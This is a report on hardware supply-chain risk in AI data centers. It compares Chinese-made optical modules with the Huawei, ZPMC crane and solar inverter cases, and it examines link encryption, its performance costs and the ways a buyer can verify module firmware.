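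The centre also couldn't confirm that the source code it read was the code running in British networks, so even a clean review would have proved little about the delivered software. The usual test is to build a program from the source and compare the result with the one the maker delivers. Huawei provided four products for this test, but its build process was too disorderly for the comparison to work at any useful scale. For example, many of the virtual machines that assembled the software still held leftovers from earlier builds.

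The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. It blamed poor engineering, but any attacker able to reach the equipment could exploit them. The NCSC's conclusion doesn't rule out a deliberate backdoor, since a planted flaw could look exactly like an accidental one.

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual report 2020* (2020) describes limited progress by Huawei. According to the board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021), Huawei later fixed all the vulnerabilities HCSEC reported in 2020 and supplied eight product builds whose source code HCSEC could link to the delivered software. But the board saw no overall improvement in software quality that year.

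#### The interception dispute

In February 2020, US officials made a more direct accusation, telling the Wall Street Journal that Huawei had secretly kept access to the interfaces police use to intercept suspects' communications on phone networks. They said Huawei staff had been able to use this access remotely for more than a decade (The Register, 2020). Many countries require phone networks to include such an interface. The equipment maker builds it but is not supposed to look at the data without the operator's permission (Meyer, 2020).

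Robert O'Brien, then the US national security adviser, said the government had evidence that Huawei had this capability (Axios, *Huawei equipment has secret "back doors," U.S. officials claim*, 2020). But he didn't present the evidence (SecurityWeek, *White House Claims Huawei Equipment Has Backdoor for Spying*), and officials declined to say whether they had seen Huawei use the capability.

Huawei denied the accusation. PhoneArena's *U.S. says it has evidence about Huawei's secret back doors* quotes a senior Huawei official as saying that only the network operator's certified staff can use the interface. Lin (2020), in *Senior Huawei Official Acknowledges Ability to Clandestinely Access Mobile Networks*, interpreted the official's comments to the Journal as a concession that the company has secret access. The denial relies heavily on rules about who may use the interface, which don't prove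 that other people are technically unable to use it. Still, proof that Huawei has secret access would be much weaker evidence than a case of Huawei using it.

The most serious public allegation of spying is a 2021 Bloomberg report that Australian officials found malicious code in a Huawei software update at an Australian phone company in 2012. The code reportedly recorded traffic, sent it to China and deleted itself after a few days. Huawei rejected the story, and no government has published the evidence. If the story is true, the attack depended on an update from the maker and on the equipment's own network connection.

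Hackers target interception systems no matter who makes the equipment. In 2024 US investigators found that Chinese state hackers known as Salt Typhoon had broken into several American phone companies and copied some information about court-ordered wiretaps. The hackers got in without a supplier's help, using stolen passwords and known flaws, including flaws in equipment from Western makers such as Cisco.

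#### Removing it

Replacing Huawei equipment is slow because it sits at thousands of sites. In 2018 the oversight board and British operators decided that an outdated operating system in Huawei's products needed an upgrade path. By the end of 2020, Huawei and the operators had dealt with 52 percent of the affected circuit boards, and another 23 percent had reached the end of their supported life. Engineers often had to visit the sites.

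The UK told operators in July 2020 to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. It did so because new US sanctions made the NCSC fear that it and HCSEC could no longer vouch for some Huawei products. In the United States, the FCC estimated that removing Huawei and ZTE equipment from the networks of mostly small carriers would cost about $5 billion, and Congress didn't provide the full amount until December 2024.

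Huawei has been on the FCC's Covered List since March 2021. Equipment on the list, which US security agencies or Congress consider an unacceptable national security risk, can't receive new US authorizations. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that wants broader bans, points out that companies may still sell Huawei models authorized earlier and that older equipment still receives firmware updates from its maker. In July 2026 the FCC extended its restrictions to other companies' devices that contain certain Huawei components.

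### Port cranes

The Chinese state-owned company ZPMC built roughly 80 percent of the cranes that move containers between ships and shore at US ports. A modern crane contains industrial computers that control its motors and record faults. Ports often connect these computers to their networks, and the crane's maker can offer to monitor and repair the software remotely. The US Coast Guard said in February 2024 that these cranes were designed to allow remote control, servicing and programming.

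Two committees of the US House of Representatives reported in September 2024 that some ZPMC cranes contained cellular modems. The cranes could work without the modems, and the ports hadn't requested them in their contracts. A cellular modem uses the public mobile network, so it can bypass the firewall between a port's network and the internet. The committees also reported that ZPMC had pressed some ports for remote access to their cranes.

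Port officials said the modems were for monitoring equipment and diagnosing faults, but at least some ports hadn't signed up for such a service. ZPMC said its cranes posed no cybersecurity risk. The American Association of Port Authorities said it knew of no security breach through a crane and disputed that cranes could track the origin or contents of cargo.

It is therefore well established that the modems are there, but not that anyone intended to use them for spying or sabotage. The same modem could send maintenance reports or let someone stop the crane, depending on what it is connected to and who has the password. A port that doesn't know about a modem can't restrict its use, so the finding is worrying even if the modems have an innocent explanation.

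The committees were also concerned that ZPMC installed Western companies' control equipment at its own sites in China, where it had an opportunity to tamper with the equipment. This concern applies more directly to modules, because a Chinese module maker has a similar opportunity when it assembles a module around an American DSP.

The modems in port cranes are a poor guide to what an optical module could do. A crane has plenty of room for a modem and stands outdoors, where mobile reception is good. A cellular radio hidden in a module would have far less room and a much weaker signal.

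The Coast Guard has focused on securing the cranes rather than removing them. By February 2024, its cyber teams had examined 92 of the more than 200 Chinese-made cranes at US ports. It issued security directives to crane owners and operators that month and again in November, but hasn't published the detailed requirements. A broader Coast Guard rule, in effect since July 2025, requires port facilities to prepare cybersecurity plans and train their staff.

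The US Trade Representative announced a 100 percent tariff on Chinese ship-to-shore cranes in October 2025, then suspended it for a year in November as part of a trade truce. Replacing cranes would be expensive even without the tariff, because a large crane costs more than $10 million, takes years to order and install, and can work for decades. But a port can keep the crane and remove an unwanted modem or block the maker's access. This deals with remote access but not with code already in the crane's computers.

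### Solar inverters

A solar inverter turns the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that the grid uses. Many inverters connect to the maker's servers over Wi-Fi or a mobile network, so that the owner can check the output on a phone and the maker can diagnose faults and update the firmware. An inverter handles little data worth stealing, but it controls whether power flows from the panels to the grid.

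The clearest case of a maker using its access came in November 2024, when inverters made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working in the United States and elsewhere. Reuters later reported that someone had disabled them from China, and that this led to a commercial dispute between Deye and Sol-Ark, an American supplier. Reuters couldn't determine how many inverters were affected or whether the shutdown disrupted the grid.

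The US government has since used a very similar case to justify restrictions. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *FCC adds foreign-produced power inverters and advanced robotic devices*, the official determination cites a foreign maker that remotely disabled inverters after a dispute with a distributor. The law firm doesn't name the maker, and it puts the dispute before the shutdown while Reuters put it afterward, but both describe products that were disabled remotely.

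Unlike in the Huawei and ZPMC cases, a maker here apparently did use its access against equipment that customers already had. There is no public evidence that the Chinese state ordered this, but a state that could direct the maker could use the same connection at a time of its choosing.

#### Undocumented radios

In May 2025 Reuters reported that US experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese inverters, and others, including cellular radios, in batteries from several Chinese suppliers. The article relied on two unnamed sources, who didn't name the makers, and Reuters couldn't determine how many products the experts had examined.

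The US Department of Energy responded that undocumented functions might not be malicious, but that buyers needed to know about them. The Federal Highway Administration took the reports seriously enough to advise road agencies in August 2025 to check for hidden radios in foreign-made inverters and batteries that power roadside equipment. Neither agency published a technical report that would let outsiders identify the devices or work out what they were for.

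#### What a mass shutdown could do

Grid frequency stays steady only while power supply matches demand. If many inverters shut down together, supply falls and the frequency drops. In continental Europe, where the normal frequency is 50 hertz, automatic systems start disconnecting customers at about 49 hertz to prevent a wider collapse.

The continental European grid keeps enough reserve to survive a sudden loss of 3 gigawatts (GW). In an April 2025 study for the industry group SolarPower Europe, the consultancy DNV warned that an attacker who controlled that much solar capacity could cause serious problems, and found that more than a dozen manufacturers each had more than 3 GW of inverters installed. The security company Forescout estimated in March 2025 that an attacker would need to control about 4.5 GW to push the grid's frequency down to 49 hertz.

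A capacity of 4.5 GW is the full output of 450,000 home inverters of 10 kilowatts each. A criminal would struggle to break into that many one by one, but a manufacturer might reach them all through its servers. These figures are estimates, and the effect would depend on sunshine, demand and reserves. The attacker could wait until the grid was vulnerable, which would not be possible with a preset trigger in a module.

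#### The July listing and the August change

The FCC added foreign-made inverters to its Covered List on July 28, 2026, after security agencies declared them an unacceptable risk. The agencies found that remote connections could let foreign companies turn off inverters or use them to collect data, according to the FCC's *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026). They also cited the lack of a secure US supply. The law required the FCC to list the inverters once it received the finding, so the listing doesn't independently confirm the risk on technical grounds.

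The July definition covered only inverters with parts that allow remote communication, control or monitoring. An FCC (2026) notice describes the changes the Department of War made in August. The list now covers only inverters designed to work with the public grid. The definition now explicitly counts wired connections such as Ethernet, and it includes inverters that can accept a communication part but don't yet have one. Inverters that qualify for a US manufacturing tax credit no longer count as foreign-made.

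The department explained that an inverter that can't connect to the grid generally threatens only the local system, whose owner can usually manage the risk. The distinction is sensible because losing power at one remote cabin is much less serious than losing several gigawatts from a shared grid.

The listing does little about equipment that is already authorized or in use. Companies can keep selling models authorized before July 28, and an FCC waiver lets makers update their firmware until at least January 2029. Allowing updates is probably better than leaving known flaws unfixed. But the same update channel could deliver malicious firmware, so the makers keep much of the access that the government gave as its reason for the listing.

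An electrician can usually replace a home inverter in a few hours, but replacing hundreds of thousands would take much longer, and Chinese companies make most of the world's supply. As with cranes, an owner can often reduce the risk without replacing the inverter. Lithuania, for example, has a law that blocks remote access from China to larger solar, wind and battery sites.

### Is the Huawei comparison wrong?

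Cignal AI calls the comparison between modules and Huawei equipment "spurious" and says there is "no bona fide security risk". It argues that modules have no external management connection and can't store or analyze traffic at the high speeds they carry it. It adds that the switches that control them are not Chinese and that many large operators encrypt their links.

Cignal AI is right that an ordinary module gives its maker no connection through which to reach it, and this is the most important difference between modules and the other products. Deye's inverters had a connection through which they could receive a command to stop. The modems on port cranes worried Congress because they might let someone bypass a port's firewall. Huawei's alleged access to phone networks would also require a network connection.

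Its claim about storage and analysis also holds for modules without altered hardware. This part of the argument is strengthened by Cignal AI's report that non-Chinese companies dominate sales of coherent modules, which are the best placed for spying. Cignal AI names Marvell, Acacia and Ciena for 400 Gb/s modules and adds Nokia for 800 Gb/s. It says all four make these modules outside China.

Cignal AI's conclusion that there is no real risk doesn't follow from its argument. It makes a strong case against the risk of data theft and remote commands, but it barely addresses preset sabotage, which needs no outside connection and which encryption wouldn't prevent.

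#### Do modules run privileged code?

Supporters of restrictions say a dangerous component can be as bad as a dangerous device. In comments that the FCC cites, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says that such components run their own firmware in the device's most privileged layer, beneath the operating system. McGuire argues that an attack there is more powerful and harder to detect, and includes optical transceivers among the components of concern.

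This describes components such as a switch's main processor well. The processor runs the operating system, so a hidden function in it could override anything the software did. But a module's firmware controls only the module, unless it can exploit a bug in the host's software. McGuire is right that an implant in a module would be hard to detect, but the claim about privilege mostly doesn't apply to modules.

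Feith and Sobolik argue that components can be hidden inside larger systems, so users don't know where the parts came from. An optical module is easier to see than a chip soldered to a circuit board, and a technician can pull it out by hand. But users still may not know where a module came from, because its brand may not show who made it.

The FCC says components with logic are a concern because they can accept firmware updates, respond to remote signals and activate dormant code. Firmware updates and dormant code are real concerns for optical modules, but remote signals are mostly not a concern for ordinary modules inside a data hall.

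The trade group CTIA objected that some components with logic play no part in routing users' traffic. The FCC replied that such parts could still disrupt communications, and cited the AcidRain malware, which erased modems. The FCC's reply is correct in principle and applies well to transceiver modules, because their microcontroller carries no traffic but can break a link.

The AcidRain malware was part of an attack on the satellite company Viasat in February 2022, at the start of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The attackers broke into the company's management network and sent destructive commands to tens of thousands of modems. The attack shows how much damage a mass shutdown can do, but it is a poor example of the danger from a hostile component, because the attackers didn't need the modem maker to be hostile. The attack also relied on modems that accepted commands over a network, and ordinary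 optical modules lack that kind of connection.

#### What "deeply embedded" means

The two sides disagree partly because they compare different things. Cignal AI quotes a Reuters report that officials want to avoid a repeat of Huawei, whose equipment became "deeply embedded" in the United States. That concern is mainly about dependence and how hard the equipment is to remove, so it applies even if modules work differently from Huawei's base stations.

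By Cignal AI's own figures, the dependence appears much greater for modules than it was for Huawei equipment. The firm says only about $150 million of Huawei equipment ever went into US networks. It estimates that Innolight sold $2.6 billion of data center optical components in the first quarter of 2026, and that large US cloud companies account for more than 60 percent of Innolight's business. If that percentage applies to these sales, those companies bought about $1.6 billion of Innolight's products in three months, roughly ten times the Huawei total.

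Cignal AI rightly argues that, because of the difference in scale, a ban would do far more harm than the Huawei ban did. Tom's Hardware reports a similar warning from an industry group that restrictions could halt data center construction. But the same scale makes a sudden loss of Chinese modules more damaging, whether the cause is an implant or an export ban. Cignal AI expects that Fabrinet, a large contract manufacturer, would need years to replace the output of Innolight and two other Chinese makers.

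Optical modules are much easier to remove than Huawei's equipment, which may be on a remote tower, or a port crane, which weighs more than a thousand tons. Replacement modules are in short supply, but the shortage will ease if other makers build more factories.

#### Applying the inverter test to modules

The inverter rules show what US security agencies consider important in a similar product. Both versions of the definition exclude inverters that cannot communicate remotely, even though a maker could program such an inverter, like a module, to fail on a certain date. The agencies evidently saw remote access as a more pressing problem than preset failure.

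By that standard, the security case against modules is weaker than the case against inverters. A module carries other machines' traffic over its Ethernet connection and doesn't use that connection to receive instructions from its maker. A lawyer might still argue that a module meets the wording of the inverter definition because it connects to Ethernet.

The agencies left out inverters that don't connect to the grid because they expected the effects of a failure to stay local. That reasoning is harder to apply to modules. One failed module also has a local effect, but a trigger set to the same date in many modules could disrupt many clusters at once. The agencies' concern about supply also applies to modules.

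The Huawei comparison is therefore misleading about how a module could cause harm, but it is a fair warning about depending on one country's suppliers. An inverter with no communication parts is technically a closer comparison, because its maker can't switch it off on demand but might have programmed it to fail. But simultaneous inverter failures could cause blackouts, while module failures would mostly make AI companies lose computing time and money.

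| Question | Ordinary optical modules | Huawei network equipment | ZPMC port cranes | Solar inverters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own outside connection? | No | Yes, through the operator's network | Sometimes, through the port's network or a modem | Often, through Wi-Fi, cable or a mobile network |
| Remote service by the maker? | No; the operator installs updates | Common, with the operator's permission | Possible if the port allows it | Common, including firmware updates |
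| What can it see or control? | Carries traffic but can't read packets; can break its own link | Calls, messages and data; can interrupt service | Crane movements and faults; can stop loading | Power output; many together could disturb the grid |
| What is established? | Firmware could disrupt links; no confirmed tampering | Serious software defects; source code that UK reviewers couldn't match to products | Modems that port contracts didn't include | A maker's products stopped working after a remote action |
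| What is only alleged? | Chinese plans to use modules for theft or sabotage | Secret use of interception interfaces; a malicious update in Australia | Use of the modems for spying or sabotage | Malicious purpose of undocumented radios |
| How easily replaced? | Minutes each, but too few non-Chinese modules | Years, with visits to many sites | Years, at more than $10 million each | Hours each, but very many installed |
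| What changed in 2025 and 2026? | The FCC considered an import ban | The FCC restricted devices containing certain Huawei components | New US port security rule; tariff announced, then suspended | Covered List entry in July 2026, revised in August |

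## Does encrypting the links protect the data?

Encryption protects the data from a hostile module if the host encrypts the data before sending it to the module and keeps the keys. The module then carries only ciphertext, which is useless without a key, and the receiving host rejects any packet the module has changed. Encryption inside the module doesn't give this protection, because the module then has both the readable data and the keys. Neither kind of encryption can keep a module working, so encryption does very little to prevent sabotage.

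### Where the keys are

The GPU, the network card and the switch chip can each encrypt data before it reaches a module. The module can carry ciphertext without changes, because its DSP recovers bits regardless of what they represent. The host normally adds the FEC check words after encrypting, so error correction also works as before.

The two hosts have to agree on a key by sending messages through the suspect modules, but key exchange protocols are designed to keep the key secret from eavesdroppers. Typically the operator gives both hosts a shared secret or certificates in advance, and the hosts use these to protect the key for the traffic. A hostile module couldn't learn the key, but it might block the exchange, so the operator should turn off any setting that lets hosts fall back to unencrypted traffic when the exchange fails.

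A module that encrypts data itself can still protect it from someone who taps the fiber between sites. It offers no protection from its own maker, whose firmware could use a key the maker already knows. The output would look properly encrypted, and the link would work normally.

Some switches have a separate encryption chip on the circuit board, between the switch chip and the module's socket. This also keeps the keys out of the module, but the buyer has to trust the encryption chip's maker.

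### MACsec, one link at a time

MACsec is the standard way to encrypt a single Ethernet link. According to IEEE's *802.1AE* page, the standard was first published in 2006, and a 2011 amendment added 256-bit keys. An ordinary Ethernet frame, a packet as it appears on one link, begins with a destination address, a source address, and a short code called the EtherType that identifies the kind of data, followed by the data itself. *MACsec Encryption for the wired LAN* (2016) and worked examples from IEEE show how MACsec changes this frame.

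1. The sending host inserts a security tag after the two addresses. The tag begins with MACsec's own EtherType and includes a packet number and a number that identifies the current key.
2. The host joins the packet number to an identifier for the sender, which gives a 96-bit starting value for the cipher, AES-GCM. The packet number never repeats under one key, so identical data produces different ciphertext each time.
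3. The host encrypts the original EtherType and the data.
4. Using the key, the host computes a check value over the addresses, the tag and the encrypted data, and adds it to the end.
5. The receiving host computes the check value again with its own copy of the key. If the two values differ, it discards the frame. It can also discard a frame whose packet number it has already seen, which stops an attacker from recording a valid frame and sending it again.
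6. If the frame passes, the host decrypts it and removes the tag.

The check value detects tampering that FEC and ordinary checksums can miss, because a module that changes a frame can't compute a matching value without the key.

MACsec originally numbered packets with a 32-bit counter. An 800 Gb/s link can carry about 67 million 1,500-byte frames a second, so it would use up those numbers in just over a minute, and the hosts would then need a new key. IEEE added longer packet numbers in 2013, which removed this limit in practice.

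MACsec protects each link separately. A switch decrypts every frame that arrives, decides where to send it and encrypts it again for the next link. This works against hostile modules because every module sits between the two hosts of one link. But the data is readable inside each switch, so MACsec wouldn't protect it if a module used a software flaw to take over the switch through the management interface.

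### Encryption from end to end

IPsec, PSP and the Ultra Ethernet security layer encrypt the data at the sending server and decrypt it at the receiving one. The switches in between can't decrypt the packets they forward, so an attacker who used a module to take over a switch would gain much less.

IPsec encrypts the contents of packets that use the Internet Protocol (IP), but not the addresses that switches need. It can also wrap a whole packet, including its original addresses, inside a new one. IPsec normally requires each machine to store keys for every connection, which becomes a burden when thousands of servers all communicate with one another.

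Google designed PSP to avoid this burden. Google's *psp-open-source project* describes it as a streamlined protocol for large data centers that borrows several ideas from IPsec. According to Netdev, a Linux networking conference, the receiving network card combines one master key with a number in each packet to work out the key for that packet's connection, so it doesn't have to store the keys for incoming traffic.

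Ultra Ethernet is a newer set of standards for AI and scientific computing networks. Semiconductor Engineering's *Network Security For AI/HPC* argues that MACsec and IPsec have the speed these networks need but not the features or scalability. The first version of the specification appeared in June 2025. The current version, described in the Ultra Ethernet Consortium's *UE Specification 1.0.3 release notes* (2026), added support for 200 Gb/s lanes, which 1.6T modules use.

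*Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (2025) explains that the security layer is optional. An operator puts network cards into groups, and every card in a group receives the same secret key. In the mode for large distributed jobs, the cards derive a separate key for each sender from the group's key and the sender's address. This scales well, but an attacker who extracted the group's key from one card could read the whole group's traffic, so smaller groups would limit the damage.

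Ultra Ethernet's security layer authenticates the data, Ultra Ethernet's own headers and the IP addresses. The operator chooses which parts to also encrypt, and can leave some headers readable for troubleshooting. One key is safe for between 2^27 and 2^34.5 packets, depending on the assumptions about attackers. An 800 Gb/s link carrying 4,096-byte packets would reach the lower limit in about 5 seconds and the upper limit in about 17 minutes, so the specification includes a way to change keys automatically.

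| Where encryption happens | Who has the keys | Do switches decrypt? | What a module can still read |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACsec in the hosts | The two hosts on each link | Yes, at every hop | Ethernet addresses and the security tag |
| IPsec | The two communicating machines | No | Ethernet and outer IP headers |
| PSP | The two network cards | No | Ethernet, IP and outer transport headers |
| Ultra Ethernet security | All network cards in a group | No | Ethernet and IP headers, plus any others left readable |
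| Inside the module | The module | No | Everything |

### InfiniBand and links between GPUs

An operator with an Ethernet cluster has several encryption options. NVIDIA's manual for its ConnectX-8 network card, which runs at up to 800 Gb/s, lists support for MACsec and hardware acceleration for IPsec and PSP. Rambus, which licenses encryption circuits to chip designers, offers one for Ultra Ethernet that runs at up to 1.6 Tb/s.

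InfiniBand has fewer encryption options. The same card supports InfiniBand, but the manual names no encryption specific to it. IPsec and PSP protect IP packets, which RDMA over InfiniBand normally doesn't use. An operator could encrypt data in software before sending it, or use a separate processor card, but would have to check that either was fast enough.

GPUs in the same server or rack usually communicate over NVLink, NVIDIA's short-range link. NVIDIA can encrypt it as part of confidential computing, a mode that keeps a customer's data secret from whoever operates the machine. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that the older Hopper generation leaves NVLink unencrypted in its multi-GPU mode. The Blackwell generation encrypts it across up to eight GPUs. VentureBeat reports that NVIDIA's newer Rubin NVL72 extends this encryption to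 a whole rack.

NVLink encryption does little to protect against hostile optical modules, because most NVLink connections use copper instead. The traffic that modules carry leaves the server through its network card and needs separate protection.

### What encryption costs

MACsec adds up to 32 bytes to each frame, which C-Pointers lists as a 16-byte tag and a 16-byte check value. That is 2.1 percent of a 1,500-byte frame and 0.8 percent of a 4,096-byte one. Ultra Ethernet adds 28 to 32 bytes, and the operator can drop a 4-byte checksum that the check value makes unnecessary.

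These extra bytes would hardly slow training. If GPUs spent a fifth of each training step waiting for the network, sending 0.8 percent more data would lengthen the step by less than 0.2 percent.

Encrypting the links requires dedicated hardware. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) puts the limit of one processor core at about 13.9 gigabytes a second with 256-bit AES-GCM. Software would therefore need about 14 cores to encrypt one direction of an 800 Gb/s link and decrypt the other. A server with eight such links would need about 115 cores for this alone.

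#### Measurements on NVLink

Measurements of encrypted NVLink give some idea of how encryption affects performance in practice, though they don't cover traffic between servers. Asad and Grunseid ran the same work on a server with eight B200 GPUs, with confidential computing on and then off. Encrypted NVLink lost 10 to 18 percent of its bandwidth, and the delay for a small write rose from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. Training on all eight GPUs slowed by 10 to 13 percent, but energy use did not rise.

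In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, Verma and Drean (2026) found a similar loss of bandwidth on B300 GPUs, about 11 percent, but training was 21 to 30 percent slower. They used different models and software, and switched the whole confidential system on and off, including encryption of the processor's memory.

Most of the delay added by confidential mode seems to come from the way it sets up each transfer, which MACsec in a switch or network card wouldn't require. Asad and Grunseid instead attribute the training slowdown entirely to encrypted traffic between GPUs. But Verma and Drean also tested Hopper GPUs, whose NVLink stays unencrypted, and each exchange still took 9 to 13 microseconds longer in confidential mode, compared with 10 to 15 microseconds longer on Blackwell. Training on Hopper also slowed by 18 to 32 percent, though with a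 different model.

The difference matters because GPU time is expensive. At $2 per GPU-hour, a 10 percent slowdown on 100,000 GPUs would cost about $175 million a year. An operator worried only about modules could encrypt the network links and leave confidential computing off.

#### Adding numbers inside the switch

Some switches add up the numbers that GPUs send, so that each GPU receives one total instead of many separate pieces. End-to-end encryption can also prevent this, because a switch can't add up numbers it can't read. Verma and Drean report that confidential mode on Blackwell disables the feature in NVLink switches for this reason.

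NVIDIA offers a similar feature called SHARP for its InfiniBand networks, and end-to-end encryption would presumably conflict with it in the same way. MACsec wouldn't cause this conflict on an Ethernet network, because each switch decrypts the data before processing it. An operator may have to choose between faster training and keeping data hidden from the switches.

### What operators encrypt

Vahdat and Hassas Yeganeh (2022) wrote in *Announcing PSP's cryptographic hardware offload at scale is now open source* that Google had started encrypting traffic between its data centers almost a decade earlier, then gradually extended encryption to almost all data in transit. Doing this in software took about 0.7 percent of Google's processing power, which gave the company a reason to move the work into network cards.

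An older Google paper on encryption in transit describes a physical boundary around space that Google controls, where only a small set of employees can access the hardware. Such a boundary is a sensible basis for deciding what to encrypt if the threat is someone tapping a cable outside, but a poor one if the threat is a transceiver module, because the operator's own technicians install it inside. If an operator encrypts only the traffic that leaves its buildings, the modules inside still carry unencrypted traffic.

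Cignal AI argues that modules pose no real risk, partly because many large operators encrypt their links. This claim about encryption is most plausible for links between sites, where the fiber crosses public land and there are few links. The claim doesn't show how many operators encrypt training traffic inside a cluster.

Encryption of training traffic is probably much less common, although the evidence is indirect. Ultra Ethernet's security layer is new and optional, and NVIDIA's manual lists no encryption specific to InfiniBand. Google's phrase "almost all data in transit" may or may not include traffic between GPUs in a training cluster. Operators could clarify this by stating separately what they encrypt between sites, between buildings and between GPU servers.

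Links inside a hall are the least likely to be encrypted, but this gap is less serious than it sounds because a spying module there would have the most trouble selecting data and sending it out. Encryption is most valuable first on links that carry finished models, checkpoints and program files, including the storage links inside the building.

### What a module can still see and do

Encryption hides the contents of packets but usually not their timing or length. An attacker using a module with packet-reading hardware could detect bursts of traffic at each training step and a different pattern when the cluster saves a checkpoint. From these patterns, the attacker might estimate how long a step takes and perhaps the rough size of the model, though this information is far less valuable than the model itself.

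An experimental method described in *Chaotic Encryption for 10-Gb Ethernet Optical Links* (2024) hides these patterns too. It encrypts the continuous stream of coded blocks on the link, so an observer can't tell where packets begin or whether there are any. The paper reports that the method added no extra bytes and did not reduce throughput. But it ran at 10 Gb/s, and its designers were still working on a way to detect altered messages.

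#### Altered and injected packets

Encryption alone doesn't prevent tampering. AES-GCM encrypts by combining the data with a stream of key-dependent bits, so flipping one bit of ciphertext flips the same bit of the decrypted data. Without the check value, a module could change a number at a known position in a packet even if it couldn't read the number. The check value is 128 bits long, so a guess would almost never be right, and the receiver drops any packet whose check value is wrong.

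The receiver also drops packets forged by the module, provided the operator has set it to refuse unencrypted ones. This prevents the RDMA attacks in which a module reuses a memory key it has captured. Even if the operator leaves the header containing the key readable, the module can't produce a valid check value for a new packet.

A packet that passes the ordinary Ethernet checksum but fails the encryption check is suspicious, because the checksum already catches nearly all accidental damage. The cause could be a faulty chip or mismatched keys, but operators should investigate such failures by module and by maker. Ultra Ethernet includes counters for errors that may indicate an attack.

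Ultra Ethernet's security layer doesn't authenticate congestion marks, because switches have to be able to add them to packets. A module with packet-reading hardware could therefore forge marks to make senders slow down. The congestion control that every Ultra Ethernet card supports reduces this risk because it doesn't cut a sender's rate for a mark alone. To cause a sharp cut, the module would also have to delay packets. False marks might also steer traffic away from a healthy path. However, a module that could do all this could cause as much trouble by damaging packets.

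#### A module that stops working

When a link is encrypted, the receiver discards any packet that a module has altered. Encryption can't stop a module from blocking traffic, because the module can do that without reading the data, for example by switching off its laser. Nertney and Mandakolathur therefore list denial-of-service attacks as outside the scope of NVIDIA's confidential computing.

If an attacker gave a module the hardware to detect a certain pattern in the data, encryption would interfere with that trigger by scrambling the pattern before it reached the module. The attacker would have to use something that stays visible, such as packet lengths, timing or a readable address. A trigger based on running hours or a date would still work.

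## Can a buyer check a module's firmware and limit what it can do?

A buyer can do both to some extent. It can check the maker's firmware files and pay specialists to read the source code, but it cannot reliably confirm which firmware current modules are running. It can also open a sample of modules to look for extra chips. Limiting what a module can do to its host is often cheaper than inspecting it, and works even if the module is malicious. But these limits cannot stop a module from turning off its laser, so a buyer worried about sabotage should also avoid depending on one maker.

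### Comparing firmware hashes

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash. A buyer can compute the hash of each firmware file it receives and compare it with the hash of the version it tested. If the hashes match, the file is identical to the tested version. This comparison can't detect an implant that the maker had already put in the tested version.

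Checking the firmware already inside a module is harder. The host can read its version numbers, and the module may also return a build number and a line of text. But the firmware itself supplies this information, so malicious firmware can return the same values as the original. A hash computed by the module has the same weakness, because malicious firmware could keep a copy of the official image and hash that instead.

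CMIS also has an optional readback function, which lets the host retrieve the image last loaded into the module. OIF leaves vendors and hosts to decide what to use it for. Readback could expose an accidental fault, but hostile firmware could return a clean copy here too.

A trustworthy check of a module's firmware has to rely on something the firmware can't control. This is called a root of trust, and it is usually a small program fixed permanently in a chip, with a secret key that the rest of the firmware can't read. If the module maker programs the root of trust, the buyer is still relying on the maker's word. Someone else needs to provide it, such as a chip company that installs the program and key before the module maker receives the chip.

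### Reading the source code

A source code review can show what the firmware does. The reviewer also needs a reproducible build to confirm that the code matches the firmware image the maker supplies. Compiling the code must produce the same image bit for bit, apart from any signature. British reviewers struggled to get this from Huawei, but it should be easier for a module because its microcontroller runs a much smaller program.

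A reviewer looking for sabotage can start with the code that controls the laser and work out what could make the laser switch off. Code that checks for a certain date or number of running hours would be suspicious. A planted flaw that looked like an ordinary mistake would be harder to find. The review would also have to cover the DSP's firmware, which normally comes from the chip's designer.

Data center operators already have an audit program, S.A.F.E., in which approved laboratories examine a product's design and code. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes shared hardware designs, runs it. The group notes that documenting the absence of a vulnerability takes significantly more work than showing that one exists. Showing that a product has no implant is likewise much more work than showing that it has one.

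*Requirements* (Hummel, 2026) sets out S.O.L.I.D., the project's security requirements for new devices. They include a S.A.F.E. review with a published summary. A product with known flaws can still be acceptable if the operator can limit their effects.

Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, which promotes an audit service sold by Keysight, lists this program's extra requirements for servers, accelerators, switches, network cards and disks, but has no category for optical modules. However, a companion page by Hummel (2026) applies the firmware requirements to every type of product, so a buyer could reasonably include them in a contract for modules.

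### Signed firmware and secure boot

A module can check the maker's signature on its firmware when it receives an update and each time it starts. In the second check, called secure boot, a small permanent program verifies the firmware before running it, so it can catch firmware that someone wrote directly to the memory chip. Hummel requires both checks, with signatures that can withstand quantum computers.

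Like any signature check, these protect against outsiders but not against the maker. An outsider who could replace the chip that does the checking would also get past them.

Old firmware is another weakness because its signature remains valid after someone finds a flaw in it. An attacker could reinstall the old version and exploit the flaw. Hummel therefore requires devices to reject older versions, but CMIS lists downgrades among the normal uses of its firmware commands. A maker could satisfy both by letting the host return to the old version while testing a new one, then blocking the old version once the host commits the new one.

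CMIS doesn't require modules to check firmware signatures, so a buyer should test a few by trying to load a deliberately altered firmware file. This test doesn't show whether the modules also check the signature at startup.

### Attestation

The usual standard for attestation is the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), from the standards body DMTF. *Updates On SPDM Specifications* (Hilland and Henning, 2025) lists proof of a device's identity and firmware integrity among SPDM's main goals. A typical check has four steps.

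1. The host reads the device's certificate and checks that an authority it trusts has vouched for it.
2. The host sends a random number and asks for the device's measurements, which are hashes of its firmware and settings that the root of trust recorded.
3. The device signs the measurements together with the random number, so it can't reuse an old answer.
4. The host checks the signature and compares the measurements with a list of approved values.

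If the root of trust is sound, attestation shows that the device loaded approved firmware. It doesn't show that the approved firmware is harmless, so it is much more useful after a source code review. It can also miss malicious code that enters the device's working memory after startup.

A hostile module maker might get around even an independent root of trust. The maker could include a trusted chip that attests to clean firmware, but use a second microcontroller to operate the laser. The buyer would have to open the module to discover this.

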